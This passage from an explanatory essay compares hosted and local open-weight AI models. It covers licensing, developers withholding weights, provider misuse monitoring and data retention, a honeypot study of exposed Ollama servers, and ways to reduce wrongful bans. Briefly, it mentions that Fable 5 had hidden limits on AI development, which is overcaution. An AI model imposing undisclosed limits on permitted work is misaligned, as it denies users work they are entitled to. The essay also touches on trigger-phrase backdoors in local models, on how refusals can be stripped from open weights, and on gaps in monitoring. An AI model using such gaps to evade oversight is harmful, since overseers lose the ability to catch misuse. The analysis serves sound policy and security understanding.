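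New models can be hard to run at first. According to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot, Amazon tuned the Ergo model for its own chips. Standard programs can run the model, but it was unclear how easily customers could run it on their own equipment.

The owner also takes over security, including blocking unauthorized access to the server from the internet. Even on a closed network, a local model can be unsafe because its developer, or someone who altered the file, may have trained it to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. No inspection can rule this out. Members of r/LocalLLaMA trusted files from well-known sites such as Hugging Face more than files from "a random torrent", and worried that legal restrictions on open-weight models would push people towards such torrents.

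Some open-weight models have licences that restrict their use. Franzen reports that Mistral planned to release Large 4 under a licence of its own. Epoch AI classes Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted but Google's Gemma 4 31B, which would fit on a gaming graphics card, as restricted. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA thought such limits hardly mattered, because most people and even most businesses would never earn enough from a model to reach them. That is reasonable for a hobbyist. A company planning to sell a product built on the model should have a lawyer read the licence first, because the developer can sue over a breach even though it can't switch off the company's copy.

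### If developers stop releasing weights

A local copy of a model can last indefinitely, but its owner depends on developers to publish better ones, which they have no obligation to do. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) argue that an organisation that relies on other people's open-weight models could reach a "dead end". It could keep using its last copy and train it further, but it couldn't rebuild the model with different data or a different design, because developers often keep their training data and methods secret. Lin and colleagues add that this secrecy prevents an organisation from checking whether the data was properly licensed or what biases the developer introduced.

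Some developers have become more selective about which models they release as open weights. Epoch AI's records show that China's Alibaba released the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025, but in 2026 offered the stronger Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API. Meta, whose Llama models helped start the local movement, did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026. Meta evidently released an open version later, since Amazon's comparison includes a model called Muse Spark Open.

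Companies release weights when it suits their business, as Lee and colleagues' forum members understood. Giving a model away can attract developers, weaken a competitor that charges for something similar, or increase demand for the company's cloud service. These motives can last for years, but they can also disappear when a company decides it would earn more by charging for each use of its best model.

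Lin and colleagues respond by building models whose data, code and training steps are public, so that anyone with enough computing power could reproduce them. The first is Gaggle, a family of small models that sort search results by relevance. They trained Gaggle from scratch on public text, did most experiments on a handful of graphics chips, and report that it competes with similar models built on other developers' open weights.

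Sorting search results is one narrow task, a long way from replacing Claude. The researchers say it would be unrealistic for them to compete with the large laboratories on general reasoning or coding. They expect their early search systems to combine their own models with closed ones, perhaps with a leading hosted model directing the work. An organisation that followed their plan today would therefore control some parts of its system but still depend on a provider for the most demanding part.

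For most firms, having many developers to choose from is better protection than training a model from scratch. American, French and Chinese companies all released large open-weight models in the last three months of 2026, and a customer would have no new models to move to only if nearly all such companies stopped releasing them. If one developer stopped, a firm that had fine-tuned that developer's models could switch to another's, but it would have to repeat the training and testing.

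## Safety monitoring and what local use removes

A firm that switches to a local model no longer has to worry about its provider's mistakes, but it also loses the provider's safety work. Much of that work is possible only because the model runs on the provider's servers. The provider can watch for misuse and close accounts, strengthen its safeguards after releasing a model, report crimes to the authorities, and respond when a user seems to be in danger.

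### What providers catch

Some of the best evidence on cyberattacks comes from Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). It covers 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) had used Claude to prepare for an attack, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for the harder job of moving deeper into a network they had already broken into.

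The attackers seem to have become more dangerous over the year. Anthropic's scoring system rated 33% of them as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. But Anthropic chose these accounts, a tiny part of its bans, because it knew enough about them to classify their methods. The 67.3% therefore doesn't describe banned users in general, and part of the rise in risk may come from a change in which attackers Anthropic noticed.

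The analysis also suggests that a provider has to look beyond single requests. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques hardly distinguishes them. The more dangerous attackers had built software that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored spying operation that used Claude Code in this way. The operation used 30 techniques, roughly the same number as many medium-risk attackers, but received the maximum risk score of 100. Anthropic says the findings helped it design the safeguards on its most capable models.

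Providers also find evidence of crimes against children. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. Anthropic made 12,614 of them after matching an upload with a known abuse image and 2,018 after a classifier flagged material that wasn't in the database. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or a child in immediate danger. These categories don't account for the other 254 reports. A report gives investigators a lead but doesn't prove a crime, and Anthropic doesn't say how many led to an arrest. If the same people had uploaded the images to a local model, the center would not have received reports of those uploads.

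There is less evidence about users at risk of harming themselves. Anthropic has a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and OpenAI reroutes some of these conversations. A provider that learns its system is missing signs of a crisis can correct the system for all its users at once.

The same is true of safeguards against attackers, as Anthropic showed when it added a classifier to Fable 5 after the shutdown. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since started drafting a common scale for judging how serious a newly discovered bypass is. The draft has four criteria:

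- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort an attacker needs to make it work
- how easily other people could find it

For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start rolling out temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. A developer can't promise this for weights people have already downloaded.

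### Why providers want to keep the data

Suppose a thief has stolen the password to a marketing employee's Claude account. On Monday the thief asks how to list the users of a server, on Wednesday how to compress a large folder, and on Friday how to send big files abroad. An IT administrator might ask any of these questions, but together, from someone who normally writes advertisements, they look like preparation for stealing data. The provider can't see this pattern if it deletes each request as soon as it answers.

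Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues for the 30-day retention rule that the company introduced with Fable 5. It says that serious misuse can involve many tasks across different sessions and accounts, and that stolen credentials are hard to detect without a record of normal behaviour.

The rule applied to every prompt and answer, including those of customers using Fable 5 through another company's cloud. It overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Many banks, hospitals and law firms found this hard to accept because only certain people may see some of their documents, and they have to notify customers and update contracts when another company starts storing them. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, according to Willing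 (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Customers could keep their old privacy terms by staying with earlier Claude models, but that meant giving up the best model.

Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers on a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer can keep the data in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. OpenAI announced a system with a similar purpose, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026.

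This arrangement should work well against the thief with the stolen password, because the firm wants to know about the theft as much as Anthropic does. It is weaker when the customer is the attacker, since the people who receive the alerts are the ones misusing the model. Anthropic has some protection against that, because it offers the arrangement only to eligible customers and its classifiers still check every request as it arrives.

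The rule hasn't changed for most customers, although Willing describes the change as a reversal. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still set a minimum of 30 days for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The temporary exemption covers eligible organisations' internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. A nine-person translation agency would probably have to accept the 30 days or use an older model.

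### What disappears with a local model

| Safety measure | Hosted model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting a pattern of misuse | The provider can compare stored requests | Only the owner has a record, if anyone does |
| Stopping a user | The provider closes the account | Nobody outside can switch the model off |
| Repairing a weak safeguard | One update reaches every user | Each owner decides whether to install it |
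| Withdrawing a dangerous model | The provider stops serving it | Existing copies keep working |
| Reporting a crime | The provider can alert the authorities | Someone near the user has to notice |

The refusals that developers train into a model don't fill the gap, because people can remove them from an open-weight model.

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that developers can't recall open weights, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace outside a monitored service. It also recognised the benefits of open-weight models for research and for people with fewer resources.

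Oversight depends more on where a model runs than on whether its weights are public. A company that hosts open-weight models for customers can watch for misuse and close accounts, much as Anthropic does. An employer can log what its staff ask a local model. Attacks also leave traces on the victim's network, whatever model the attacker used. Moving to a local model removes the hosting company's chance to catch an attacker, but the other chances remain.

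To judge how much risk open-weight models add, researchers compare what attackers can do with them to what they could do without them. If a criminal could get equally good help from a search engine or a hosted model, the open-weight model adds little risk. This comparison has become less reassuring as open-weight models have improved. An independent evaluation described in a Lawfare commentary found that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with closed models released one or two months earlier. It was weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the abilities that worried officials most about Fable 5.

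Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trail by four to seven months in cybersecurity. If that is right, good safeguards on a hosted model give defenders that long to repair their systems before an open-weight model offers similar abilities without a provider monitoring their use. A bank with a large security team can use that time, but a small firm that updates its server once a year will hardly benefit.

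Attackers already use both routes. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the rise to attackers combining automated tools, which security teams had built to test their own defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One of these tools was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

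A provider can find and act against the accounts behind resold access, which is a good reason for the bans on resale described earlier. It can do nothing about an open-weight model on an attacker's own machine. The NCSC didn't estimate how many attackers used each route, so its warning doesn't show how much of the rise better monitoring could have prevented.

The agency also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This fits the NCSC's earlier forecast that AI would increase the number and impact of intrusions up to 2027, mainly by improving existing methods. So far, the added danger from these models has been faster, more persistent and cheaper attacks on weaknesses that defenders know how to fix.

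### Do bans push people to local models?

Strict enforcement could defeat its own purpose if it drove people to models that nobody monitors. There is no good evidence that this has happened on a large scale. Nobody has published data on how many banned users switch to local models or what they do with them.

The nearest evidence is what members of r/LocalLLaMA wrote about their motives before the bans of 2026, but Lee and colleagues didn't measure how many of those members had lost an account. After Belo's ban, Molina advised using more than one AI platform, which doesn't require a local model. A provider could learn a lot by asking people whose accounts it had restored what they used in the meantime.

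If people do move to local models, skilled attackers are probably the most likely to do so, and some may avoid monitored services from the start. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* makes this point about the 832 accounts. Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, so its figures probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

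Less skilled attackers have more trouble leaving hosted services, because local models are harder to set up. A ban may stop someone who depends on Claude. But the automated tools the NCSC warned about work with cheap open-weight models, so a ban is becoming less of an obstacle for these attackers too.

Banning attackers from hosted models achieves less as open-weight models get better, which a calculation with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose the average attacker does 5 units of damage with a hosted model whose safeguards block some requests, and 7 with a weaker local model that blocks nothing. If the provider bans 100 attackers and 40 give up, the other 60 do 420 units of damage with local models, compared with 500 if all 100 had stayed. The bans reduce the damage as long as fewer than 71% (5 ÷ 7) of the attackers switch to local models. If better open-weight models raise the damage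 per local attacker to 9 units, that threshold falls to 56%.

Wrongly banned users are mostly harmless, so when an accountant who summarises leases moves to a local model, the loss of monitoring has almost no direct effect on safety. It may reduce safety indirectly, because each such customer adds to the demand for unmonitored tools, which gives developers a reason to make them easier to install, including for criminals. This is plausible, but the added demand is probably small compared with that from hobbyists and firms that want privacy.

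Mistaken bans on security researchers can harm the public as well as the researchers. Their requests look like an attacker's, so a classifier is more likely to flag them, and at least two people whom OpenAI had approved for defensive work reported losing their accounts in 2026. When a researcher has to continue with a weaker model, vulnerabilities they would have found and reported may stay open longer.

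### Attacks on self-hosted models

People who leave a provider also have to protect the model from strangers themselves. Many owners run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that other software can reach over a network, by default without a password. If the owner opens it to the internet, anyone who finds it can use the model, delete it or download another onto the server. An internet search engine listed nearly 20,000 Ollama servers open to the public in 2026. A separate study counted 152,137 over 362 days, though it may have counted some servers more than once because their addresses changed.

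To see who would come looking for such servers, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, ran four decoy Ollama servers for 84 days from 29 June 2026. Two were in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two were on a university network. Two of the decoys gave fixed answers. The other two kept a temporary record of each visitor and could do simple sums, but none of the four ran a real model.

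The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses, or about 870 a day each.

| What the visitor wanted | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the server and its models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| A response from a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| To download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

About 57% of the prompts were tests that used simple arithmetic, such as 7 times 8, to check quickly whether a working model was answering. Only 19 prompts asked for plainly harmful material, such as a recipe for an illegal drug.

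Some visitors clearly meant harm. They tried to read passwords and cloud credentials stored on the server, or to install software that would mine cryptocurrency on it. In 29 cases they tried to create a model under the name of a well-known one, possibly to trick the owner into using it. In 27 requests they tried to insert messages asking for a Bitcoin donation.

The total number of requests is a poor guide to the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the total, and legitimate research services also scan the internet for open servers. A decoy without a model also can't show what visitors would do with a real one. Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use the decoys to attack a third party, but an attacker who had found that the model was fake would have had no reason to try.

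Owners can avoid nearly all of this by keeping the model off the public internet. If the translation agency's computer accepts connections only from the office, strangers can't send it requests. The danger is greatest for someone who opens the server to work from home and forgets to add a password. That person may have chosen a local model to protect clients' documents, but the open server is easier to break into than a hosted account. It can also harm other people, because it gives attackers free use of a model that no provider monitors.

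### Objections to monitoring

Safety monitoring is a form of surveillance, because a provider looking for attackers has to scan, and sometimes store, everyone else's work too, including legal advice, medical records and private journals. A hacker could steal the stored records, or a court could order the provider to hand them over. A well-protected local model may therefore be safer for a therapist organising patient notes, even though nobody outside can check how the therapist uses it.

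Safeguards also give a few companies power over other people's tools. Forrester observes that Anthropic decides how sensitive Fable 5's safeguards are, and so what counts as acceptable risk for research and security teams around the world, "without any real public governance structure". Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development were an example of this danger. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA went further and saw safety as a pretext for large companies and regulators to take control of the technology.

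Members also argued, correctly, that bad actors will exist whether or not open-weight models do. But access to models may increase the damage each one can do. Anthropic found that people with little skill could use AI for work inside a victim's network that once required an expert.

Defenders also need dependable access to AI models. The export order in June cut security teams off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for two weeks or more, and Anthropic wrote afterwards that defenders need certainty about access to powerful models. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. A hospital's security team has good reason to keep a local model ready, because it needs its tools to keep working during an attack.

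These objections are strongest against monitoring that customers can't see or challenge, and weaker against a provider that scans for a short list of serious crimes, tells its customers what it is looking for and lets an outsider check its mistakes.

### Middle courses

Providers could reduce the harm from mistaken bans without giving up monitoring. They can often safely warn a user first, because their classifiers can keep blocking dangerous requests while the user responds. An honest customer can then explain, or find out which employee was responsible. A provider should skip the warning if someone has stolen the account or an attack is under way. Anthropic already says it may issue warnings, but Belo didn't get one.

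Human review could also come before a ban. Anthropic says a person who looks at an alert can confirm misuse and clear false positives. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's own staff do this, and they know whether a colleague was running an authorised security test. Anthropic could give smaller business customers 24 hours to answer an alert before it closes their accounts. Consumers have no security staff to vouch for them, so they would still depend on an appeal, which works only if a person reads it. A provider without enough people to read every appeal at once might start with long-time paying customers, because fraudsters rarely have years of ordinary use on their accounts.

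Verified access suits people whose legitimate work looks dangerous. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved partners, and it has extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Verification lets a provider relax its safeguards for a hospital's security team without relaxing them for everyone. But large organisations qualify more easily than independent researchers, and anyone who steals an approved account gets a more powerful tool. Providers also need to take approval into account when they enforce their rules. OpenAI's approved researchers still lost their accounts. OpenAI might have prevented this by sending any alert about them to someone who knew they were approved.

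Renting an open-weight model from a host that watches for misuse keeps some oversight and most of a local model's independence. It doesn't help people who can't send their documents to any outside company.

Developers can also supply safeguards for local models. Meta and Google, for example, have published small classifiers that owners can run alongside a model to check requests and answers. A school that offers a local chatbot to pupils has good reason to use one. An attacker running their own model will leave it out, so these tools protect people from accidents and from other users of the same system, but not from the owner.

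Better default settings would help owners who never think about security. Ollama could refuse connections from the internet until the owner has set a password. That would turn away most of the visitors Elzer and colleagues recorded, and it would not let anyone monitor what the owner does with the model.
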